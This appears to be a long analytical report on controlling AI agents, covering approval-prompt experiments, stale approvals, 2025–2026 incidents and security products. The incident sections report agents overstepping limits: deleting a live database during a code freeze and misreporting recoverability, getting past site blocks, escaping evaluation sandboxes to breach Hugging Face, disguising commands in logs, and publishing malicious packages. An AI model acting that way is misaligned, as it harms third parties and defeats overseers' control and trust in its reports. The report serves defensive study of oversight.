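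Privacy limits also affect what anyone can learn from real use. When Anthropic compared harmful actions in real sessions with and without auto mode, it used only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data, and those users may not be typical.

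## Does human approval work as a control?

All four approaches leave some decisions to a person. In Auth0's example, the system asks for a person's approval before it issues a token for a large refund. A policy engine can hold the report email until the finance manager agrees, a person has to approve a mission, and Claude Code's monitor prompts the user after repeated blocks. All of these controls are weaker than they look if people approve requests carelessly.

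Agents also work faster than people can review. If the report agent takes one action every ten seconds and asks the manager to approve each one, she gets 360 requests an hour. In one experiment, described below, people took a median of 16 seconds to answer an ordinary approval prompt. At that pace, she would need more than an hour and a half to answer an hour's requests.

### When to ask

The simplest form of approval is a prompt before every action. With plan approval, the agent lists the steps it intends to take and the manager approves the list once. A threshold limits prompts to actions above some level of risk, such as a refund over $50 or any email that leaves the company.

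The company can also review the result after the agent finishes. Anthropic reports that Nuro's research agents work overnight and return finished code changes for review by morning. This suits work that nobody uses until a person accepts it, but not the report email, which the manager can't recall once the agent has sent it.

### Approval by reflex

In its August post, NIST compares frequent approval requests to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends someone login prompts until the person approves one without thinking. An agent can have the same effect without an attacker, because users learn to click "allow" to keep working. The log then contains an approval from someone who never considered the action, which undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide.

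NIST also warns about elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to tools) that lets an agent ask the user for more information. An agent could use it to ask for a password, and a user who answers prompts by reflex might enter it.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone is weak evidence of whether human approval works as a control, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all harmless commands. Users' settings are better evidence. About 62% of users have either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

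*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information (some reports involved both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports don't include cases where a prompt prevented harm, so these figures don't show how often approval fails.

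Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, mentioned in the previous section, measured this more directly. The testers refused the planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six commands that auto mode's monitor missed, so adding a human check to the monitor would have raised the share of planted commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

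The testers worked in an artificial project, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That seems plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, so the interruptions don't show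 that users were catching dangerous actions.

### What the approver of the report email needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to the quarterly report. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

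Researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 approval decisions, and half of the requests violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
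| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising it may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the last screen did 7.9 percentage points better than the one before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The last screen didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with each of the two screens.

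For the report email, the last kind of screen would show the finance manager her own instructions word for word. It would list the exact recipients and attachment, using the system's records rather than the agent's description. It would also show that the agent built the attachment from customer records, link to the steps where it did so, and mark any gaps in the log.

The reviewer might still need to open the attachment, because the tracker behind the screen gives a file the sensitivity of everything the agent used to write it. The same warning could therefore appear on a harmless table of totals.

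### Flight plans

NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as an alternative to constant prompts. These plans can reduce consent fatigue and keep sensitive information out of prompts, but NIST doesn't explain how they work. @IT, a Japanese technology news site, describes the idea as defining the range of permitted actions beforehand and stopping the agent if it leaves that range.

A flight plan for the quarterly report might let the agent read the quarter's totals, look up three named competitors and send one email to three recipients. The manager would approve it before the agent read any web pages, so instructions hidden in those pages couldn't influence what she approved. An enforcement point would still have to hold the agent to the plan, and the manager can't foresee everything a legitimate task will require.

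There is some evidence that people pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. However, a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another technical approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a related experiment. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading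 private data, and blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach.

The rules caused little of the harm. Participants set 81% of them to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. They may have assumed that their rules had dealt with the worst requests. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

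In a third group, a model reviewed each action and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions, and participants approved 46% of them. A monitor can therefore detect a problem and still fail to prevent it because the user approves the action.

Yan's experiment doesn't test flight plans directly, because its rules covered broad categories and a flight plan describes one task. It also counts any action the task didn't call for as overreach, though some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Still, a plan that requires the agent to ask for approval at most steps would leave the manager with nearly as many decisions as before.

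### Approvals that go stale

An approval can be right when someone gives it and wrong by the time the agent acts. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, a claims agent is allowed to approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The agent still has permission to make payments and the approval is still on file, but that approval was based on the old estimate.

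The proposed remedy is the allowance described earlier, a permission for one action that the controller cancels when a relevant fact changes. To identify relevant changes, the controller records every fact, rule and authority limit that the decision used. New information goes into a log that the system can add to but not edit. An entry that changes one of the recorded inputs triggers a new decision, and other entries have no effect. The $7,200 estimate therefore sends the claim to a senior reviewer. Even if the estimate later returns to $4,800, the old allowance stays cancelled.

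The last check comes at dispatch, just before the program holding the payment credentials sends the instruction. That program checks with the controller whether the allowance is still current. The system blocks new log entries from the controller's reply until the instruction is sent, so no recorded change can make the reply out of date. The check will still miss a revised estimate that hasn't been logged yet.

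A second example shows how a badly informed approval can be followed by one that goes stale. An insurer's software finds three exceptions to its guidelines in a property insurance application. The agent summarises them as "one material issue", and a junior underwriter approves the policy from that summary without authority. A senior underwriter then reviews all three exceptions and gives a valid approval, but an inspector reports a fourth before the policy takes effect, so the controller cancels the allowance again. It also stores the agent's summary separately from the three original findings, so the summary can't replace them in the record.

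Bhadane and colleagues tested their controller on 42 scripted cases they wrote themselves, 27 with a failure and 15 without. They compared it with a version that made each decision once and never checked it again. In 15 cases, an approval became invalid after it was given. The controller held 14 of those actions before dispatch. In the other case, the facts changed after dispatch but before the action had taken full effect, so the system had to compensate for it afterwards. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect without the later checks and one took effect with them.

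The comparison was bound to favour the new design, because the alternative had no way to revisit earlier decisions. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary check of the current amount just before payment would have caught the $7,200 estimate. Their design also records which approval the agent is relying on and what evidence supported it, which would help an auditor.

Checking again also creates more work for people. The number of proposed actions that went to a person rose from 5 of 43 to 14 of 43. One of the harmless cases needed a second decision only because the amount had changed within the same authority limit. More requests mean longer waits, which make approvals more likely to go stale.

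The quarterly report has the same weakness. The finance manager might approve the email at noon, the accounts team might correct the revenue figure at three, and the agent might send the report with the old figure at five. Tying her approval to a hash of the attachment would catch an agent that altered the file, but it would miss this error because the file hasn't changed.

### Who decides when to ask

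Kaptein and colleagues argue that approval is a step a policy can call for, not a policy. Somebody still has to decide when the system requests approval, what it shows the reviewer and what the approval permits. They add that an agent may have broken a rule before it reaches the approval step, for example by typing customers' names into a web search.

One of their example policies blocks a high-risk agent from any external action unless the execution path already contains a human approval. Any earlier approval in the task satisfies this condition. If the manager approves an email to the auditor, the agent can then send a second email to anyone. Limiting each approval to one exact action would fix this.

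The best argument for keeping a person involved is that she may know things no rule covers, and Kaptein and colleagues accept this argument. The finance manager might know that one of the recipients is about to join a competitor, or that the board hasn't seen the figures yet. These facts may not appear in any system the agent uses. A company can write a rule for such a case after it happens, but it can't list every case beforehand.

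She can use that knowledge only if she is paying attention, and the experiments suggest that attention varies enormously.

| Reviewers | Bad requests shown | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent (Anthropic) | One per session | 13.6% |
| 34 people approving every action of a simulated assistant (Yan) | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| 20 volunteers with a short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
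| 20 volunteers with the consequence screen (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The testers who saw the fewest bad requests did by far the worst, and their situation was the closest to real use. The tasks and the people also differed between groups, so the rarity of bad requests may not be the only reason.

### Where approval is worth its cost

If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a 33-second decision costs about 55 cents. If she also wrongly refuses 14% of legitimate requests, as the volunteers with the consequence screen did, and each refusal causes ten minutes of extra work at the same rate, that adds about $1.40 per request, for a total of roughly $2. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and she catches half of those, the company pays for 20,000 reviews, or about $40,000, for each harm it prevents. That could be worth paying to prevent a leak of the customer list, which could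 easily cost more, but not to prevent a bad draft.

These figures are a reason to ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that are expensive and hard to reverse. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls on its public API were irreversible, though a model classified the calls with limited information. If the same share applied to the report agent, asking only about irreversible actions would cut the manager's 360 requests an hour to about three.

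Automatic checks can handle many of the other decisions. When Hossain and colleagues had their tracker block actions without asking anyone, the number of attacked runs in which one small model did something forbidden fell from 52 to 6 out of 120. When the tracker lacks the evidence to decide, they suggest sending the case to a person and telling them what is missing. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

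Human approval suits the quarterly report email because it goes out only four times a year, a mistake could be costly, and the finance manager knows the recipients. Even if she spends ten minutes reading each attachment, the reviews take 40 minutes a year. Approval would work poorly for a support agent that sends thousands of emails a day, because its reviewer would soon be clicking "allow" by reflex. The company would do better to restrict which records each of that agent's emails can draw on and require approval only in unusual cases.

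## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about missing controls

Real incidents show which controls companies had left out and how long it took anyone to notice, but they don't isolate the effect of a single control, as experiments like those on approval screens can. Five incidents are publicly documented in enough detail to test the four views.

Two of the five incidents involved products already on sale. In July 2025 the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database. In August 2025 intruders used stolen tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot made by Salesloft, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. In the other three, AI companies were testing their own models. An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026, and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data,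 in July. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

The third and fourth columns of the table are judgements about what would have happened, not findings.

| Incident | Authority held | Would a narrower grant have prevented it? | Would a check on each action have prevented it? | Who noticed first, and when | What ended it |
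|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Write access to the live database | Yes | Yes, if deletions needed approval and the user refused | The user, while working with the agent | The deletion was already complete |
| Salesloft Drift | Drift's tokens for its customers' accounts | Partly: less data per token, and an earlier expiry | Only if Salesforce made the check | Salesloft, by day 12 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens |
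| Medicare portal | Public access without a login | No, because the agent held no grant there | Probably, with a rule to stop when a site refuses | OpenAI, after 54 days | Not publicly known |
| Hugging Face | A shared credential for an internal service, then other people's exposed tokens | Not the escape, but it could have limited the spread | Probably, if the agents couldn't reach the checker | Hugging Face, in about two days | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI stopped the tests a week later |
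| Anthropic's evaluations | An internet connection nobody meant to provide | Yes, if network access counts as a grant | Probably, with a list of permitted targets | Anthropic, after up to three months or so | The runs ended; one model stopped by itself |

### Stolen credentials

The Drift theft is the best support for putting credentials first. Google's researchers found that it began by 8 August, lasted until at least 18 August and involved no flaw in Salesforce's platform (Krebs on Security, 2025). The thieves presented tokens that Salesforce accepted. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

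Short-lived access tokens alone would have done little, because the intruders also had refresh tokens and could use them to get new access tokens. Limiting the lifetime of the refresh tokens might have worked. The law firm McDermott reports that the intruders were inside Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025. If they took the tokens then, the tokens still worked at least 39 days later, so a 30-day limit would have made them useless. Tying each token to a key would have helped only if Salesloft kept the keys somewhere the intruders hadn't reached.

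No check or monitor inside Drift could have stopped the data theft, because the thieves used the tokens directly on Salesforce. Salesforce could have limited how much data a chatbot's token can export, or raised an alarm when the volume jumped.

Salesloft revoked the connections late, on 20 August, two days after the last theft that Google dated. In its alert, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security points out, did not indicate that tokens had been stolen. Google disclosed the theft on 26 August. The thieves had also used Drift tokens on 9 August to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. The security company Wiz passed on advice to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift, since a customer that replaced only its Salesforce token could have left other tokens working.

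### Permission the agent already had

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted his production database, which held live records. He had told it to change nothing during a code freeze. The agent also wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin described the episode in public posts, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

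The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, so no enforcement point applied it. A credential for a separate development database would have prevented the deletion even if the agent ignored every instruction. Masad announced that separation as one of Replit's fixes, along with a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. An alert or a session stop would have come too late. A rule that held every deletion for approval might have worked, though the experiments in the previous section suggest that a user late in a long session could have approved the deletion.

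In a smaller incident in July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a made-up tip that a spam filter caught before it reached investigators. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Anthropic's account in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anyone can use the form, so there was no credential to withhold. A system that refused every unlisted action, as Oswal and Cadeddu propose, would have blocked the tip unless somebody had listed form submissions as allowed.

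### Action outside any permission

The Medicare portal publishes statistics on Australian health programmes that anyone can download without an account. OpenAI's agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. It was blocked repeatedly, got past the blocks and reached non-public files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI says the material was aggregate statistics and internal file names. The government says the agent also wrote files to an internal server. That claim is still under investigation, and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published account doesn't confirm it. Neither side has found evidence that the agent saw patient records.

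The missing control was a limit on what the agent could do after a site refused it. A rule could have ended the attempt at the first refusal, or a circuit breaker could have suspended the agent after several. A narrower token couldn't have prevented the incident because the agent had no token for the portal. A list of approved websites might not have helped either, since an official source of health statistics would be an obvious one to approve. The report agent from the earlier example might need the same limit after a refusal, because it also looks up facts on other organisations' websites.

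The Hugging Face intrusion began in a cybersecurity test in which models try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they all shared an internal service that supplied software packages. The isolation failed at this service, which gave the agents a route to the internet and a place to leave messages. The AI evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with one staff member of Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

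The case is a hard test for the principle of least privilege because the agents needed permission to install packages, and METR found that this permission was enough to post messages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an earlier compromise of the same service, after which staff withdrew the agents' shared credential from new work and rebuilt the service. The agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt version came online. Each agent needed a separate package service with no path to the outside.

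Narrow permissions slowed some agents inside Hugging Face. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a single production machine and could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's system refused its requests for wider listings and secrets. Other agents found credentials with much broader permissions. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

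A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left the test machines connected to the internet, so Anthropic's models had no barrier to get past. The prompt told the models they had no connection and set no limits on where they could look for their target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six affected runs among the 141,006 reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In the most serious incident, four runs reached a real company's database containing several hundred rows of production data. The affected organisations also had security gaps, including weak passwords and services that required no login.

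A network block would have prevented all three incidents, whatever the models believed. Like a credential, it is a limit set before the agent starts, but no identity system or token server provides it. These incidents therefore support restricting agents in advance more strongly than they support restricting them through credentials.

The incidents also show that a company cannot rely much on the model to stop itself. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that the system might be real, but concluded that it was still in a simulation and published a malicious software package. The public registry removed the package automatically after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. In the third incident, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only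 after it had broken in. Anthropic cautions against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

### Alerts that didn't stop the work

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms before the Hugging Face intrusion. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and gaining internet access it shouldn't have had. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found the message board again, but the on-call staff advised them that stopping the run was unnecessary. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to an administrator-level compromise of the package service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood what the messages between agents meant.

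Monitoring therefore worked better than the response to its alerts. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the June alert came two weeks before the breach and didn't prevent it. OpenAI's new rule on responding to alerts may matter more. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

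The way the agents came to misbehave gives some support to session control. The test's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. An earlier limit on hopeless tasks would probably have ended many sessions before the agents looked for workarounds.

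The order to stop the agents did not take effect at once. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version running. In a separate test on 19 July, agents had regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind.

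METR and OpenAI disagree somewhat about how far the logs can be trusted. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised commands it ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither document reconciles the two statements. Either way, a company is safer with records from the systems that receive an agent's requests, because the agent can't easily rewrite them.

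### Products and models under test

The models in the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents ran without the filters and monitoring that the companies apply to released products, because the tests measure what a model can do without them. Their task was also to break into something. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an office agent would attack another company, but better evidence of what a capable agent can do to a boundary that nobody has checked.

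Anthropic says its ordinary safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the automatic review normally used in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. It also found that Codex's instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by more than 99%. These claims come from the companies that sell the safeguards, and OpenAI made its measurements after it knew what to look for.

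The Medicare incident is harder to classify because it happened in an internal evaluation, but the task was ordinary research on the public web. It may therefore be better evidence of how everyday agents behave than the hacking tests are. The police tip came from a released model doing routine browsing. The Replit and Drift incidents required no unusual capability, and companies that use agents today are most exposed to failures like those two.

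### How long it took to notice and to tell

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* cites delays of 72 days for the police tip and 84 days for the Medicare portal. Its author is the chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells incident response and benefits if slow disclosure worries its customers. Dates in two other articles match these figures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* cites Philadelphia police as saying that the tip arrived on 18 July and that Anthropic found it on 28 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June and that OpenAI notified the government on 10 September.

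The 72 days are the time until Anthropic discovered its own model's action, whereas the 84 days are the time until the Australian government heard about the breach. The table lists the two delays separately.

| Incident | Until the company responsible found it | Until it told those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 84 days |
| Philadelphia police tip | 72 days | 81 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations (earliest case) | About 3 months | About 3 months |
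| Hugging Face, from entry into production | 9 days | 9 days, though Hugging Face already knew of the intrusion |
| Salesloft Drift | 12 days | 12 days for the first alert, 18 until Google disclosed the stolen tokens |

Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to find the problem but was quicker to report it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach on 11 August and took 30 days to notify anyone. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations its models had broken into and nine days to tell the police.

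The recipients lost time too. OpenAI emailed its report to a public mailbox that Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, checked once a day. The agency took five days to pass the report to Australia's signals intelligence directorate.

These delays affect what investigators can still find. The TechRadar article warns that many companies keep logs for only 90 days. On that schedule, Services Australia would have had six days to save its records of 18 June. Records of Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, might already have been deleted.

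Affected organisations often didn't know they had been breached. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed theirs, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Hugging Face was the exception, catching and containing the attack without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. Its disclosure led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents and say so publicly, and Anthropic began its review two days later. A letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, criticises the company for missing its earliest incident for roughly three months.

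### How representative the cases are

The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. Its total is over 80 when other documented cases are included. Neither number can serve as a rate, partly because the unit varies. The Hugging Face attack counts as one incident but involved about 700 agents, while Anthropic's three incidents came from six runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures have weakened that objection, but companies that never review their logs still won't find incidents to disclose.

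The sample also leaves out most cases in which a control worked. When a narrow token stops an agent from deleting a database, or a rule blocks an email, the result is an error message that nobody reports. Published incidents therefore can't show which control prevents the most harm.

Most of the details come from the companies whose agents caused the harm. METR's investigation is the main exception, but its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the range of dates and could redact non-public information. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their remit did not include assessing whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations with much deeper access, including complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models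 involved. With that access, outsiders could rerun the agents with one control added at a time, which would be a much better test of each control than the judgements in the first table.

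## Where products place the control, and what each place costs

The missing control belonged in a different place in almost every incident. It was a limit at the database for Replit's agent, a limit at Salesforce in the Drift theft, and a network block for Anthropic's test machines. A company buying a security product for agents therefore needs to know where the product sits, which the marketing doesn't always make clear. In *Identity security at RSAC 2026*, the Omdia analyst Thiemann (2026) reports seeing signs for "security for AI agents" all over a large security conference but little clarity about which layers a complete system needs.

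Software could stop the report email at several places. The email starts in the agent's own program, and sending it requires a token from an identity provider, the service that signs in users and agents. It may pass through a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. Then it leaves a machine over a network and arrives at the mail service.

| Place | What it can see | What it can stop | How an action gets past it | Who usually runs it |
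|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own program | The prompt, the steps so far and the proposed call | Any call that the code submits for checking | A script makes the call directly, or a developer leaves out the check | The team that builds the agent, or the supplier that hosts it |
| Identity provider | Who wants access, for whom and to which system | New and renewed tokens | The agent uses an API key or a token it already holds | The IT department, on a supplier's service |
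| Gateway before tools | The contents of each request and reply it carries | A single request, or a whole session | The agent reaches the tool by another route with another credential | The security team |
| Machine or network | Files, programs and connections; the contents of some traffic | Access to files and destinations that nobody has allowed | The agent sends the data to an allowed destination that passes it on | The infrastructure team or a cloud provider |
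| Receiving system | The request, the token and the system's own data | The request, whatever route it took | The request is within the agent's permissions | The system's owner, often another company |

### Inside the agent's program

Arcjet sells checks that developers build into an agent's code. According to Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents*, the code submits a proposed action to Arcjet, which applies written policies and returns a decision. A policy might restrict an email's recipients or attachments, or set a range for refunds. The application then stops the action, asks a person or explains the refusal to the agent. Arcjet can also check a tool's output, and it links the steps of a run, so a policy for the report email could depend on the earlier reads.

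Arcjet's control is placed where it has the fullest view of the task, but the application has to enforce the refusal itself, so a script that the agent writes could bypass Arcjet.

Oswal and Cadeddu call checks in the agent's own process the most common approach and structurally the weakest, because the same team changes the agent and its checks in the same release and under the same pressure. Arcjet partly addresses this because a security team can change the policies without touching the application, but the developers still choose where the code requests a decision. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company builds an alternative, accept that in-process checks are enough for an agent that has a short, fixed list of actions, works inside one organisation and never has to prove its conduct to outsiders. Many simple office agents probably fit this description.

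In Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents with little or no programming, Microsoft runs the software that checks the agent's actions. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains that Microsoft Defender, the company's security product, inspects each tool call before it runs. If Defender finds the call suspicious, it blocks the call, notifies the user and raises an alert for the security team. Administrators switch this on, so it doesn't depend on the employee who built the agent. They also have to set up a separate connector, which is easy to miss. Without it, Defender still blocks suspicious calls, but the alerts don't appear in its portal, so the security team could miss an attack.

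### At the identity provider

Microsoft sells Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in the service many companies already use to sign in employees. When an agent requests a token for one resource, a feature called Conditional Access checks the company's if-then rules, such as a block on agents Entra has identified as high-risk, to decide whether the agent gets it. The resource then uses the details in the token to decide what to allow. Entra applies the rules again only when it issues or refreshes a token, although some resources can react to certain events almost immediately.

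An identity provider can cut off an agent without cooperation from the agent's developers. But it doesn't receive the requests the agent makes with its token, so it can't distinguish an agent that makes one customer lookup from one that makes 40,000.

The documentation clearly describes other gaps. An agent that uses an API key bypasses Conditional Access entirely. When an agent works on behalf of a signed-in user, the rules for that user apply, so a rule aimed at agent identities wouldn't cover the report agent while it acts for the finance manager. Some agents have their own user accounts, with a mailbox and access to chat. Neither a rule for "all users" nor a rule for agent identities covers these accounts, so an administrator who wrote both could reasonably but wrongly believe that they covered everything.

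Okta and IBM sell similar controls. In April, Okta (2026) announced the general release of Okta for AI Agents. IBM's *Agentic AI identity management* describes registering each agent, linking its actions to the person who authorised them, and revoking its access instantly.

### In a gateway before the tools

Akeyless, which sells software for managing passwords and keys, offers one of the more complete gateways. Its *Why AI Agent Identity Requires Runtime Enforcement, Not Another IdP* describes roughly these steps. The cloud platform that runs the agent has already given it a signed identity, as it does for other programs. The customer specifies in Akeyless which of these identities to trust and which systems they may reach, so nobody has to register each new agent. When the agent makes a request, the gateway first checks ordinary permissions. It then uses the prompt, the request and the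 agent's past behaviour to assess whether the action fits the agent's task. If the request passes, the gateway inserts a temporary credential into the connection, so the agent never receives it, and destroys the credential afterwards.

The product, Runtime Authority, has since left its public test phase. Help Net Security's *Akeyless adds real-time enforcement for AI agents in production* reports that staff can now watch live sessions and end one immediately. It also repeats the company's claim that a compromised agent "has nothing to steal and nothing to leak". The claim is true of credentials, but the report agent would still have the customer records it had read. Akeyless doesn't say how often the product's judgement about the agent's task is wrong. The monitor in Claude Code makes a similar judgement and missed 17% of real overeager actions, so Runtime Authority probably misses some too.

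Saviynt's access gateway works in the same position. In an example from an SC Media article that quotes only Saviynt staff, a user asks an agent for his own sales opportunities in Salesforce. The agent retrieves everyone's opportunities and then filters them, so the answer is correct, but the agent has read data it shouldn't have. Unlike an identity provider, a gateway can refuse the broad query and can also remove sensitive data from a reply.

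Ping Identity's *What Is Runtime Identity?* describes checking every request against policy and current risk, and sometimes requiring extra verification before a sensitive action. HashiCorp and its owner, IBM, divide the work among four products. According to HashiCorp's *Secure AI agents with continuous identity and runtime control*, Vault issues temporary credentials, Boundary opens connections without revealing the credentials, Vault Radar searches for leaked secrets, and IBM Verify checks who is acting.

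A gateway has to interpret the contents of requests to be of much use. Oswal and Cadeddu note that an ordinary API gateway can allow or block an agent's access to the payments system, but can't control which payments the agent makes.

### On the machine and the network

Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. One part, OpenShell, is free, open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. According to Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works*, a program called the supervisor removes unneeded privileges and sets which files the agent can open before it launches the agent. These limits last as long as the sandbox does, but operators can change the network rules while the agent works.

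Ordinary outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, which checks the destination and which program sent it. For some types of traffic, the proxy can also examine the request itself and, as NVIDIA describes, let an agent read from a service but not write to it. The limits also apply to code the agent writes and programs it starts, which closes the main gap in Arcjet's approach.

The proxy adds the real credentials for outside services only after a request has passed the checks. Another NVIDIA page, however, describes injecting a GitHub token into the sandbox and purging it when the sandbox closes. The pages may describe different versions, or the injected token may be a placeholder. A buyer should find out which, because an agent can leak a real token it can read.

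The supervisor runs inside the sandbox it guards, so an agent that defeated the sandbox might be able to interfere with it. The platform's optional second part, Sentry, addresses this by running on a separate processor, the BlueField-4. NVIDIA (2026) explains that in one of its server designs, this processor sits on the machine's only path to the AI model. An agent cut off from its model can't choose another step, even if it has tampered with the software around it, though a script it has already started may keep running for a while. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports Nvidia's claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent in milliseconds.

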